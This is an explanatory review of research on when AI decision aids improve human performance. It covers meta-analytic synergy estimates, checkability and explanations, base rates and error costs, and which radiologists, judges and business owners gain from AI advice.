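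I² is a proportion, so it can be high even when the differences between effects are small, provided that each experiment is precise. The variance of the true effects measures how large the differences are. In the 2024 review, this variance is 0.40 for augmentation and 1.19 for synergy. If the true effects follow a bell curve, about 95 per cent of them lie between −0.6 and 1.9 for augmentation, and between −2.4 and 1.9 for synergy. On the same assumption, the aid helps its user in about 84 per cent of cases like those studied, and there is synergy in about 42 per cent. The raw count for synergy is similar, at 140 of the 315 results that measured accuracy on decision tasks (44 per cent).

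A hospital can infer from these averages that a new system will probably help its doctors, though perhaps only slightly. The averages are very little help in predicting whether doctors using the system would do better than the system alone.

*AutoAnalysis* also calls for caution because AI agents searched the literature, selected the papers and copied out the numbers. The researchers and a second AI model from a different company both checked 30 papers at each stage. The second model agreed with 90 per cent of decisions about which abstracts to keep and 83 per cent about which papers to include, and it found no errors in the means, standard deviations or sample sizes. These checks were small, and two models can make the same mistakes. A bigger worry is that smaller experiments reported larger gains from AI, which can happen when small experiments with disappointing results go unpublished.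 However, a standard method for estimating missing experiments detected none, and leaving out unusual results changed the averages only to 0.45 and −0.20.

Both reviews also looked for features of the tasks, people and systems that predict where support helps. They examined one feature at a time, so a feature may appear to matter only because it often occurs with another that does. *AutoAnalysis* also did not correct for the number of comparisons, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat its patterns as hypotheses to test. We can be more confident that a feature matters if there is also a plausible mechanism and an experiment that varied it.

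### Which of the two is stronger alone

The relative strength of person and system predicts the outcome best. In the 2024 review, when the AI was more accurate than the person, aided people beat unaided people by 0.73 but fell 0.53 short of the AI alone. When the person was more accurate, aided people beat unaided people by 0.39, which counts as synergy because the unaided person was already better than the AI. People who are weaker than the AI therefore tend to gain more from its help, but those who are stronger are more likely to outperform both the AI and their own unaided work. *AutoAnalysis* also found larger gains over unaided people when the AI was stronger.

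The 2024 review describes an experiment in which Cabrera, Perer and Hong gave people two tasks, using the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time on each task. On fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI, which was still worse than the AI alone. On pictures of birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the AI, which was better than either people or the AI alone.

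Thomas Malone, one of the reviewers, explains in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together* that people who are better than the AI at a task are probably also better at knowing when to trust it. Some arithmetic supports this. On the hotel reviews, people who followed 78 per cent of the advice at random, and otherwise relied on their own judgment, would also have scored 69 per cent, so the result gives no sign that they could tell good advice from bad. On the birds, following advice at random would have pulled them below 81 per cent, because the AI was less accurate than they were. To reach 90 per cent, they had to tell good advice from bad. If their errors were independent of the AI's, for example, they could have reached that score by accepting all of its right advice and about a fifth of its wrong advice.

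However, some participants also saw descriptions of how accurate the AI was on the type of case in front of them, which may have been more useful for birds than for reviews. Knowledge of the subject is only part of the explanation, because equally discerning users are less likely to achieve synergy with a stronger aid, as Lehner's model showed. As AI systems improve, they will be stronger than people on more tasks, so augmentation should become more common and synergy less common.

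### Deciding and creating

In the 2024 review, tasks that asked people to choose among options or give a number had an average synergy of −0.27. Tasks that asked them to create something, such as a text or an image, had an average of 0.19. The average for creation tasks comes from only 34 results and could be zero, but the difference between the two averages is statistically significant.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work combines parts that need insight with routine parts, so the person and the AI can each do the parts they are better at. But in most of the decision experiments, the AI and the person each made the whole decision, and the person then picked an answer. Creative work also leaves more room for partial agreement. An editor can keep two paragraphs of a draft and rewrite the third, while a radiologist must either recall a patient or not.

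The comparison between creative and decision tasks is less informative than it looks, because the tasks also differed in whether people or the AI performed better alone. On creative tasks, people using the AI beat the AI alone by 1.07 but unaided people by only 0.52, so the AI was usually weaker than people. On decision tasks, they beat the AI alone by 0.22 and unaided people by 0.65, so the AI was usually stronger. The advantage of creative tasks may therefore come mostly from how poorly AI systems wrote and drew at the time. *AutoAnalysis* reports that with newer systems, people and AI perform about equally on creative tasks, while the AI is clearly better at decisions.

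Creative work doesn't guarantee synergy either. In one experiment from the 2024 review, people edited AI-written summaries of online posts. The edited summaries scored 5.5 out of 7, compared with 4.7 for the AI alone and 5.8 for people who wrote their own.

### What only the person knows

Suppose a shopkeeper uses a program that forecasts ice cream sales from past sales and the weather. She knows there will be a street festival outside her shop on Saturday, which is not in the program's data. She can use this information to improve the forecast even if she is worse than the program at estimating the effect of the weather. Without such information, she can only second-guess how the program weighted past sales and the weather, and it is probably better at that than she is. This example illustrates Amin and colleagues' point about overlapping information.

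One set of results in the 2024 review fits this account. On tasks with numerical data, aided people fell 1.08 short of the better of person and AI, the worst figure for any type of data. For images, the average was close to zero (0.07). When the data is a table of numbers, the person and the model usually have the same facts, and a statistical model is good at weighing them. A person may, however, notice something in an image that the model missed. This interpretation is tentative because there were only 24 numerical results and the tasks differed in other ways.

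In a study by Lee and colleagues (2021), physiotherapists assessed patients correctly 75 per cent of the time, and an AI system did so 87 per cent of the time. The therapists then reviewed an analysis of the individual patient and told the system which features of the case needed correcting. With these corrections, the system was right 93 per cent of the time. The therapists improved the result despite being less accurate than the system, because they supplied information about the patient and left the system to weigh it.

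Strictly speaking, this reverses decision support, since the person advised and the system produced the assessment. The 2024 review found only three experiments that divided the work in advance, with an average synergy of 0.22 and an interval from −0.42 to 0.87. *AutoAnalysis* links a division of labour to more augmentation and more synergy, but does not show that the division caused either. People also do not always use extra information well, as research on radiologists with access to a patient's clinical history illustrates.

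### How cheap it is to check the advice

Some advice takes much longer to check than other advice. You can check a suggested crossword answer in a second, but to check that a 300-page contract contains no unusual clauses, you have to read the contract. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain, and accept advice unchecked when the effort isn't worth it.

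They tested this idea with mazes that had four possible exits. A simulated AI named one exit and was right 80 per cent of the time. Some participants saw only its answer, and others also saw its route highlighted on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, its route passed through a wall, so anyone who traced it could catch the error.

The first experiment had 340 participants and used small, medium and large mazes. Among people who saw only the answer, over-reliance was higher on medium mazes than on small ones. Highlighting the route made no clear difference on small mazes, which people could easily solve themselves. On large mazes, it reduced over-reliance and made the final answers more accurate. This is what the theory predicts, because tracing a line through a large maze is much less work than solving it.

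The researchers had also predicted a reduction on medium mazes but did not find a clear one. They suggest these mazes were too easy. That may be right, but the theory does not specify in advance how hard a task has to be, so it could fit almost any result here.

Their other experiments varied the effort and the reward directly. Giving the route as a list of moves ("left, up, right") led to more over-reliance than highlighting it, and was no better than giving no route. When the highlighting turned blue where the route crossed a wall, over-reliance fell to zero, although only 15 people saw this version. In an experiment with 114 participants, people accepted wrong advice less often when a correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned one cent.

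These results suggest that support is safest on tasks where an answer is hard to find but easy to verify. Mazes are an unusually clear case, since a person can see when the AI's path runs into a wall. Many decisions that matter to organisations cannot be checked this way. A program that predicts a borrower will default can display her income and debts, but the loan officer cannot check the prediction itself until years later.

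Explanations have also failed to help on other tasks. In *The effects of explanations on automation bias*, Vered, Livni and colleagues (2023) tested several kinds in a strategy game and a simulated radiology task. The explanations saved time, but did not reduce over-reliance on the system and sometimes increased it. Perhaps they made the advice quicker to accept without making its errors easier to see. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, de Jong, Paananen and Tag (2025) had people find the shortest path through a network, a puzzle much like the maze, and correct short texts. Showing only part of an explanation reduced over-reliance, and performance again varied with the difficulty of the task.

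### Hard cases and hidden limits

People need more help from a decision aid on hard cases, but they also find it harder to notice when the aid is wrong on those cases. They could allow for these errors if they knew which cases were too hard for the aid. Users of generative AI often don't know this, because it sometimes fails at tasks that people don't find difficult.

The best-known demonstration involved 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group and the language model GPT-4. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues call the uneven boundary of what AI can do a "jagged frontier" (*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, 2026). They ran the experiment in 2023 and released a working paper that September (Harvard Business School, *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust*, 2026), so the results come from a model that is now several generations old.

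About half of the consultants developed an idea for a new shoe through 18 small tasks, such as dividing the market into segments and drafting a press release. Those without AI scored an average of 4.4 out of 10. Those with GPT-4 scored 5.7, and those who also received a short introduction to using it scored 5.9. Both groups with AI also finished more of the tasks and worked faster.

The other consultants had to solve a business problem using figures and interviews. The researchers had checked beforehand that GPT-4 would not solve it without human guidance. Of the consultants working without AI, 84 per cent found the right answer, compared with 71 per cent of those with GPT-4 and 60 per cent of those with GPT-4 and the introduction. The gap between the two GPT-4 groups could be due to chance. The consultants with AI took 26 to 31 minutes on average, compared with 38 for those without, and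 graders rated their answers as more coherent even though more of them were wrong.

The effect of GPT-4 without the introduction, converted to Hedges' g, was about 2.4 on the shoe tasks and about −0.3 on the business problem. The firm and the model were the same, and both assignments looked like ordinary consulting work. This shows why a pooled average is a poor guide to any single use. The researchers chose the business problem because it was hard for the model, so the result does not show how often support makes performance worse. Newer models would probably solve that problem, but consultants today still need to know where the current model fails.

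People can learn something about which tasks a system helps with by watching it work. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. The tool failed at one, three or five of them, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then stated how much they would pay to use the tool on a new diagram, knowing that a correct result would earn them 50 cents.

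People who had seen one failure bid 27 cents on average, compared with 24 cents after three failures and 21 cents after five. The average bid was 23 cents when the failures were on simple diagrams and 25 cents when they were on complex ones, a gap that chance could explain. The researchers had expected failures on simple diagrams to discourage people more, because such failures make a tool seem unpredictable. They now suggest that people may not mind an odd pattern of errors as long as they can see it. The pattern was easy to see in this experiment because all the failures were at one end of the complexity scale.

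The bids also suggest that people adjust too little to a tool's success rate. When success pays 50 cents, a tool that succeeds nine times in ten is worth 45 cents per attempt, and one that succeeds half the time is worth 25. Bids fell by only six cents between these two conditions, although the tool's value fell by 20. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, so they may have doubted that they would match the success rate they had seen. Even so, such caution leads people to rely too little on a good tool and does little to limit their reliance on a poor one.

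On many tasks, users never find out whether the advice was right, so they cannot learn where the aid fails. Participants in most experiments don't find out either. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 review and found only ten in which participants were told the correct answer after each case. The typical experiment was a single session of 30 cases with no practice. Average synergy was 0.12 in the conditions with feedback and −0.17 in those without. Neither figure is clearly different from zero, and the evidence that they differ from each other is weak.

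No experiment in the set compared the same task with and without feedback, so something else about those ten papers may explain the difference. If learning explains it, the pooled averages underestimate what people could achieve with an aid they had used for months on a task with prompt and reliable feedback. Weather forecasters get this kind of feedback because they find out the next day whether they were right to overrule their model, while a doctor who sends a patient home may never hear what happened.

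### Rare events and unequal errors

Whether an aid helps can also depend on how common the condition is, even if the aid and its users behave the same way. In an invented example, doctors without an aid detect 70 per cent of people who have a disease and raise a false alarm for 5 per cent of those who don't. With the aid, they detect 85 per cent and raise a false alarm for 8 per cent. The table applies these rates to 10,000 people in a screening programme, where 1 per cent are ill, and to 10,000 in a specialist clinic, where 20 per cent are.

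| Invented figures | Screening programme | Specialist clinic |
|---|---|---|
| People who are ill | 100 | 2,000 |
| Cases found, unaided | 70 | 1,400 |
| Cases found, aided | 85 | 1,700 |
| False alarms, unaided | 495 | 400 |
| False alarms, aided | 792 | 640 |
| Accuracy, unaided | 94.8% | 90.0% |
| Accuracy, aided | 91.9% | 90.6% |

The aid makes the doctors slightly more accurate in the clinic but less accurate in screening, where the 297 false alarms it adds outnumber the 15 extra cases it finds. But accuracy is a poor measure for screening, because a doctor who declared everyone healthy would be right 99 per cent of the time and would find no one who was ill.

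A better measure takes into account how much harm each error does. In screening, the aid prevents 15 missed cases at the price of 297 false alarms, so it is worth having if a missed case does more than 19.8 times as much harm as a false alarm (297 ÷ 15). In the clinic, it prevents 300 missed cases at the price of 240 false alarms, so a missed case needs to do only 0.8 times as much harm. In general, the aid helps when:

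harm of a miss ÷ harm of a false alarm > (healthy people ÷ ill people) × (rise in false-alarm rate ÷ rise in detection rate)

For screening, the threshold on the right side is 99 × (.03 ÷ .15) = 19.8. If the disease were ten times rarer, the threshold would be about 200. The aid might still be worth having for a fatal disease with a cheap follow-up test, but probably not for a slow-growing disease with a risky one.

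This matters for reading experiments because researchers often include a far higher proportion of ill patients than a clinic would see, so that they can test detection with a manageable number of cases. With the aid, the doctors in this example would be six percentage points more accurate in an experiment where half of the patients were ill, but almost three points less accurate in the screening programme. The calculation assumes that they detect the same share of cases in both settings. They may detect a smaller share in screening, since people can become less watchful when they rarely find anything.

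Vaccaro and colleagues point out that in settings such as radiology and bail, including a person may be worthwhile even if it lowers overall accuracy, provided she prevents a few very harmful errors. Many of the experiments they pooled measured only overall accuracy, so a negative average for synergy does not settle whether people should be involved in such decisions.

### Which features are well supported

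The evidence is best for the relative strength of the person and the system. It predicted the gain over unaided people in two reviews that shared almost no papers, and simple arithmetic explains much of the effect. The role of rare events and unequal errors follows from counting, so it needs no experiment, but each organisation has to supply its own figures. An organisation can examine both factors before adopting a system by testing its staff and the system separately on a realistic mix of its own cases.

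A clear mechanism and several experiments support the claim that decision support helps more when its advice is easy to check, but the experiments come from one team and use one kind of puzzle, and explanations have failed to help on tasks where checking is harder. The difference between deciding and creating rests on 34 results for creative work and may simply reflect the relative strengths of the person and the system. There are good theoretical reasons to expect information that only the person has to be valuable, but little direct evidence beyond the physiotherapy study. The evidence that a system's hidden limits cause harm comes mainly from one business problem and a model from 2023, and the evidence that feedback promotes synergy comes from comparing different experiments.

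## Which people gain, and can it be known in advance?

An aid can improve one doctor's performance and worsen a colleague's on the same patients. An aid's treatment effect on a person is the change it causes in that person's performance. If treatment effects depended on something easy to look up, such as years of experience, a hospital could give the aid only to the doctors who would gain from it. One might guess that the weakest doctors gain most, because they have the most mistakes to correct.

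An experiment with chest X-rays tested this guess on 140 radiologists. Each read X-rays from 60 patients, drawn from a pool of 324, and gave the probability, from 0 to 100, of each of 15 findings, such as an enlarged heart or a broken rib. For some readings, they also saw an AI system's probability for each finding. Most (107) read 30 patients' X-rays with the AI and another 30 without it, while the other 33 read all 60 both ways. The researchers had a reference probability for every finding and measured error as the distance from it, so a radiologist who said 30 when the reference was 10 had an error of 20.

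The average treatment effect was close to zero, but effects on individual radiologists ranged from 1.295 points worse with the AI to 1.440 points better. These numbers are small partly because they average over 15 findings, many of them rare. Without the AI, the radiologists' errors ranged from 6.1 to 14.2 points, and the middle half of the group were within about two points of one another, so a gain of 1.4 points could move someone well up the ranking. On the single question of whether an X-ray was abnormal, effects ranged from 8.9 points worse to 5.6 points better.

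Who benefits also depends on the measure. With the AI, the share of real findings radiologists detected rose by 1.9 to 11.8 percentage points, while the share of absent findings they correctly ruled out changed by between −4.0 and +3.1 points. Some radiologists therefore found more disease but also raised more false alarms.

### Experience and specialty

After the experiment, 136 of the radiologists answered a survey about their years of experience, whether they specialised in chest radiology, and whether they had used AI tools before. To see how well an ideal predictor could do, the researchers first split the radiologists at the median treatment effect. The upper half gained 0.47 points, while the lower half lost 0.36.

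Any such split would show a gap even if the AI affected everyone equally, because luck puts some people above the median. To allow for this, the researchers used shrinkage, a method that moves each person's estimate towards the average and moves noisier estimates further. The gap of 0.83 points was calculated after this adjustment.

The researchers then tried to predict each radiologist's effect from the three survey answers. The half predicted to gain more improved by 0.07 points, and the half predicted to gain less improved by 0.09. None of the three answers predicted the effect on its own either. The margin of error around each figure is about 0.3 points, so the researchers could have missed a modest real difference, but the survey answers did not come close to identifying who gained.

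### A false link between weakness and benefit

Measured skill seems a more promising predictor of benefit than years of experience, but a simple analysis of it can mislead because of regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good or bad results to be followed by more ordinary ones. A golfer who has a terrible round will probably play better the next day, whether or not she buys a new club. When the researchers compared each radiologist's unaided error with the treatment effect, using all the cases for both, regression to the mean produced a false link in which each extra point of unaided error went with 0.357 points of extra benefit.

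Suppose two radiologists are equally good, with a long-run error of 10 points each, and the aid has no effect on either. Ann gets an unlucky set of unaided cases and has an error of 12, while Ben gets a lucky set and has an error of 8. With the aid, both have an error of about 10. Ann appears to have improved by two points and Ben to have worsened by two, so the aid seems to help the weaker radiologist and harm the stronger one. The mistake is using the same unaided score both to measure Ann's skill and to calculate her improvement, because her bad luck then makes her look both weaker and more improved.

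The size of the illusion depends on how much luck there is. If the aid changes nothing, and luck on the aided cases is unrelated to luck on the unaided ones, the apparent benefit per point of unaided error is:

variance due to luck ÷ (variance due to skill + variance due to luck)

For Ann and Ben, luck accounts for all the variation, so the ratio is 1. The coefficient in the X-ray experiment was 0.309 before correction for measurement noise. A useless aid could produce a coefficient of that size if luck accounted for about three tenths of the variation in unaided scores.

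To remove this illusion, the researchers used split sampling, measuring a radiologist's unaided skill on one set of cases and the treatment effect on another. If Ann was unlucky on the first set, her luck on the second will be average, and the aid will correctly appear to do nothing for her. The table shows the results for five groups of radiologists, ordered by unaided error. A positive number means the AI reduced error.

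| Unaided error | Effect, same cases for both | Effect, separate cases |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | −1.15 | −0.25 |
| Second | 0.08 | −0.21 |
| Third | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Fourth | 0.98 | 0.30 |
| Highest | 0.41 | −0.42 |

In the middle column, the best readers seem to lose more than a point, and most of the others seem to gain. In the right-hand column, the weakest and best readers both lose slightly, and the overall slope is no longer statistically significant. This removes the apparent evidence that weak readers gain more, but it does not prove that weak and strong readers gain equally, because the estimate for the weakest group is very uncertain, with an interval from −2.2 to 1.1.

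The AI also did not make the radiologists more alike in accuracy. In a separate split-sample comparison, the group with the lowest error without AI had an error of 8.0 points with it, while the group with the highest had an error of 14.9 points with it. Choosing a skilled radiologist for a difficult X-ray therefore still matters, even when the AI is available.

The quality of the advice predicted the effect much better than anything about the radiologist. When the AI's probability was within 20 points of the reference, it reduced the radiologists' error by 0.7 points on average. When it was more than 80 points off, it increased their error by 16.8 points. Probabilities that were too low did less harm than those that were too high by the same amount. The researchers caution that these differences do not show how radiologists reason, because some X-rays are hard for everyone and the AI's errors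 were therefore not random. Other work on the same experiment found that the radiologists also gave the AI's probabilities the wrong weight.

### Are beginners easier to mislead?

Beginners could be more vulnerable to wrong advice even if they gain as much overall as experienced people. The best-known evidence comes from *Automation Bias in Mammography*, in which Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assign breast X-rays to BI-RADS categories, a standard scale that guides what doctors do next. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each X-ray. It was right for the first ten and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

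When the AI's suggestion was right, the least, moderately and most experienced readers all chose the correct category about 80 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, the figures were 19.8, 24.8 and 45.5 per cent respectively. Experience seems to have offered some protection, though the most experienced readers still got more than half of these cases wrong. That group had only five members, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, the journal's publisher.

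Nobody in this experiment read the X-rays without advice, so beginners might have got most of the 12 cases wrong anyway. Sánchez adds that the supposed system was wrong far more often than systems in clinical use. The experiment is good evidence that readers at every level can follow bad advice, but weaker evidence about how much more it harms beginners.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* compares how nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, on brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, all three experience groups did about equally well without AI, rating the scan as unremarkable in 60 to 63 per cent of readings. When shown the false mark, the least experienced readers did so in only 23 per cent of readings and the moderately experienced in 47 per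 cent, while the most experienced stayed at 63 per cent. Only the AI's mark changed between the two conditions, but each percentage comes from 30 readings, so the exact sizes of the differences are uncertain.

An even smaller experiment had a similar result. Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, gave clinicians written records of children and a program that underlined possible signs of autism and suggested a diagnosis. Trainees were right in 69 per cent of cases when the program was right and in none when it was wrong. Fully trained clinicians were right in 56 per cent of cases when the program was right and 67 per cent when it was wrong. Only about ten decisions in the experiment involved wrong advice, so two or three different answers would have changed the result.

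The results from a larger group are harder to reconcile with the idea that experience protects people. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025) asked 259 Swedish doctors and medical students to judge from 21 photographs of children's eardrums whether each ear was normal, had fluid behind the eardrum, or had an acute infection, which may call for antibiotics. They judged the photographs first alone and then with invented AI advice, which was right for 18 photographs and wrong for three.

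| Percentage right, alone → with advice | All 21 images | Right advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 64 → 74 | 69 → 83 | 35 → 17 |
| Up to 5 years' experience | 61 → 73 | 64 → 81 | 40 → 24 |
| 6 to 10 years | 64 → 75 | 67 → 83 | 42 → 27 |
| 11 years or more | 69 → 80 | 71 → 87 | 56 → 36 |

Every group gained 10 to 12 points overall. When the advice was wrong, the most experienced doctors lost 20 points, more than any other group. Hedman and colleagues nevertheless conclude that wrong advice misled the less experienced more often, and write that the most experienced were not misled. They base this on an index of automation bias, which was 1.4 for students and 0.9 for the most experienced doctors.

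The two claims differ partly because they use different measures. Students lost half of their few right answers, and the most experienced doctors lost about a third of a larger number. But doctors with six to ten years' experience also lost about a third, so only the students and perhaps the newest doctors stand out by the share of right answers lost. With just three wrongly labelled images, one unusual eardrum could have produced any of these differences.

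Participants may have changed some answers for reasons other than the advice. When they had the right answer and the aid agreed with them, they still switched to a wrong one 9 per cent of the time. People sometimes judge the same blurry picture differently the second time, and this inconsistency may explain part of what looks like automation bias.

### Do gain and risk fall on the same people?

Many researchers combine these findings to warn that the people who gain most from an aid are also those it can harm most. Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca (2026) write in *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* that "gain and risk concentrate in the same group". They cite a Taiwanese study, in which the most junior readers improved most, for the gain and the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues for the risk.

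An experiment with 231 emergency physicians in Türkiye could test only the gain from AI support, because all the AI's markings were correct. The physicians looked at 20 chest X-rays, half of them from patients with a pneumothorax, which is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. They said whether they saw one, and then, after seeing the AI's markings, whether they would order a CT scan. The share of cases in which they wanted a scan rose by 25 percentage points among recent graduates and by 13 to 14 points among doctors with more experience.

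Cırıl and colleagues also measured the share of subtle cases that physicians "captured", either by spotting the pneumothorax alone or by ordering a scan afterwards, because wanting more scans does not necessarily mean making better decisions. This share rose by 30 percentage points among general practitioners, 32 among trainees in emergency medicine and 29 among specialists. General practitioners had the most to gain because they had missed more cases to begin with, but they made the least use of correct advice. After seeing the AI's markings, they captured 59 per cent of the subtle cases they had not identified alone, compared with 75 per cent for trainees and 79 per cent for specialists.

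There are two reasons to be cautious about these figures. Capture, by definition, can only rise, and 30 per cent of the answers were inconsistent. For example, a physician saw a pneumothorax and then said that the AI had led her to decide against a scan she had never requested. When the researchers left out the inconsistent answers, the overall increase in requests for scans fell from 18.6 points to 5.1.

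Lehner's model also gives a reason to doubt the warning. In the model, apart from any time lost in weighing the advice, an aid helps a user only where she would have been wrong alone and hurts her only where she would have been right. A weak user is wrong more often, so if she responds to advice exactly as an expert does, she gains more from the aid and loses less.

Suppose the aid is right 90 per cent of the time, and a beginner and an expert both accept 80 per cent of its right advice and 60 per cent of its wrong advice. Working alone, the beginner is right 50 per cent of the time and the expert 80 per cent.

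| Invented figures | Gain from right advice | Loss from wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner (50% right alone) | 36 points | 3 points |
| Expert (80% right alone) | 14.4 points | 4.8 points |

The beginner would have to accept 96 per cent of the wrong advice to lose as much as the expert. The most experienced doctors in the eardrum experiment may have lost the most points because they had more right answers to give up. The warning is correct only if beginners accept much more of the wrong advice than experts do. They did on the brain scans, but the evidence from the eardrum experiment is unclear.

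"Risk" can also mean how often people are wrong when the aid is wrong, whether or not they would have been wrong without it. Beginners do worst by this measure in nearly all of these experiments. A patient harmed by a missed diagnosis may not care whether the program caused the error, but a hospital deciding whether to give beginners the program should. Without it, beginners would make many of the same errors and lose its help on the other cases.

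By this arithmetic, weak radiologists should have gained more, which makes the X-ray result more surprising. They may use correct advice less well, as the general practitioners seem to have done, or the AI may make errors on the same X-rays as they do. Vulnerability to wrong advice probably had little effect on the overall result, since the AI's probability was within 20 points of the reference for 176,130 of the judgments in the analysis and more than 80 points off for only 371.

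Research on other medical tasks is mixed on whether experts or non-experts gain more from AI. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies, each with at least 30 clinicians. Nine found that AI improved the performance of experts and non-experts by a similar amount, six found a larger improvement for non-experts, and two found a larger one for experts.

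This count leans towards non-experts, but a hospital could not base a rule on it. It weights small and large studies equally, and a small study can easily report "a similar degree" because it has too little data to detect a difference. "Expert" could also mean a subspecialist in one study and any qualified doctor in another. Two studies in the review did find that experts were less likely to follow incorrect advice, which agrees with the brain-scan results.

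### Judges and entrepreneurs

Two studies outside medicine followed people making real decisions, and both found large differences between individuals. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang examined 37,855 bail decisions by 62 judges in a large American city. A bail judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing a court date or being arrested again, and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode it in 12 per cent of the cases where it recommended release and 54 per cent of those where it recommended detention.

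A lenient judge may see more misconduct simply because she releases more people. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 85 per cent of defendants, they asked how many would have offended or failed to appear if the algorithm had chosen which 85 per cent to release. Nobody knows what a detained defendant would have done if released. But the court assigned cases to judges almost at random, so judges saw similar defendants, and the researchers could estimate the missing outcomes from the records of judges who released nearly everyone at a given level of risk.

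An estimated 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have, and 69 per cent did worse than if they had chosen defendants at random. On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points. The remaining 10 per cent did better than the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as the others, so the difference lay in which recommendations they rejected.

The better judges had no more years of experience than the others, and having a law degree or having worked as a prosecutor made no significant difference. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group, but no other background characteristic showed a clear link, and one link among several tested can arise by chance. The judges differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on defendants' mental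 health, drug use and finances, while the others put more on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had committed a serious violent crime while on release.

These results are about synergy because Angelova and colleagues compared the judges with the algorithm alone. All the judges had the algorithm's advice, so the study cannot show which of them would have done worse without it.

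*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 640 small business owners in Kenya, whose businesses ranged from poultry farms to fast-food shops. Half received a business adviser built on GPT-4, which they could message on WhatsApp, and the others received a standard business guide. The researchers tracked revenue and profit over two months and found no clear effect on average.

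This average combines opposite results. Among owners whose businesses had been doing worse than the median, those with the AI adviser were about 8 to 10 per cent worse off than those with the guide. Among owners who had been doing better than the median, the adviser seems to have raised performance by about 15 per cent, though this gain could be due to chance. The difference between the two groups is statistically significant. Prior use of ChatGPT made no detectable difference to the effect.

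The researchers sorted people by past performance, the same step that produced the false link in the X-ray experiment, but regression to the mean cannot explain their result. Owners who have had a few bad months will probably recover somewhat whether or not they received the guide. Comparing struggling owners who received it with those in the randomised control group removes the effect of this recovery, so the control group protects against the same error as split sampling does.

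The weaker performers lost in this study, contrary to what one might expect. In their first draft, Otis and colleagues suggested that struggling owners had asked for help with harder problems. A later version attributes the gap to which advice the owners chose to follow, not to the questions they asked or the advice they received. The adviser usually offered three to five suggestions at a time, and an owner had to judge which would work in her shop. This later explanation fits the findings on the judges, who also differed in when they departed from the algorithm. However, the researchers arrived at it after seeing the results, and they had already changed their explanation once.

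### Familiarity with AI, confidence and the enjoyment of thinking

Familiarity with AI did not predict the treatment effect among the radiologists or the Kenyan owners, but it may matter in a more complex way. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries a military-style task in which they identified aircraft and could change their answers after receiving advice. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge tended to rely on it too much, a tendency that levelled off among the most knowledgeable.

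If that pattern is general, a yes-or-no question about AI experience won't detect it, because the "yes" group mixes people who know a little about AI with people who know a lot. The radiologists answered such a question. But the aircraft experiment tested the general public, and knowing about AI is different from knowing how to read an X-ray. Jackson and colleagues found only two studies of whether knowledge of AI affects clinicians' performance with it. One found no effect, and the other found that it harmed performance.

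Self-confidence can help people resist incorrect advice, but it can also make them reject correct advice. Jackson and colleagues cite a study in which more confident clinicians were less likely to follow incorrect advice. In the eardrum experiment, men and women were about equally accurate alone, but men were more confident, rating their certainty at 4.1 out of 6 on average, compared with 3.8 for women. With advice that was mostly right, women reached 77 per cent accuracy and men 73. According to Hedman and colleagues, men were also more inclined to keep a wrong answer when the aid was right. Men and women may have differed in other ways, so this is only weak evidence that confidence explains the gap. Still, a confident user should do relatively well with a poor aid and relatively badly with a good one, so confidence is a poor predictor of who will gain unless the quality of the aid is also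 known.

It would be more useful to know whether a person's confidence rises and falls with their accuracy. Lehner and colleagues showed that users who can predict their own failures can gain from an aid even if they cannot predict when the aid will fail. Participants in the eardrum experiment had some of this ability. They were less accurate alone on the three images that would later come with wrong advice, and they were less confident about them, at 3.2 compared with 4.0 for the others.

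This did not protect them when the advice was wrong. Their accuracy on the three images fell from 41 to 25 per cent, while their average confidence stayed at 3.2. They seem to have known that these eardrums were difficult and so turned to the aid, which is sensible unless the aid is also less accurate on those images. The clinicians in the autism experiment were also about as confident when the program was wrong as when it was right.

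Need for cognition is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking, which psychologists measure with a questionnaire. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that cognitive forcing, which makes users think before they can accept advice, helped people with a high need for cognition more than it helped others. An interface meant to make people check advice therefore probably gave less help to those least inclined to check it.

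### Huber's objection to designing for cognitive style

In the 1970s and early 1980s, many researchers hoped to build decision support systems around cognitive style, the user's habitual way of taking in and using information. An analytical manager might receive tables and formulas, for example, and an intuitive one charts and summaries. George Huber argued against this approach in *Cognitive Style as a Basis for MIS and DSS Designs* (1983), concluding that the existing research was too weak to yield practical design rules and that more research of the same kind was unlikely to produce them.

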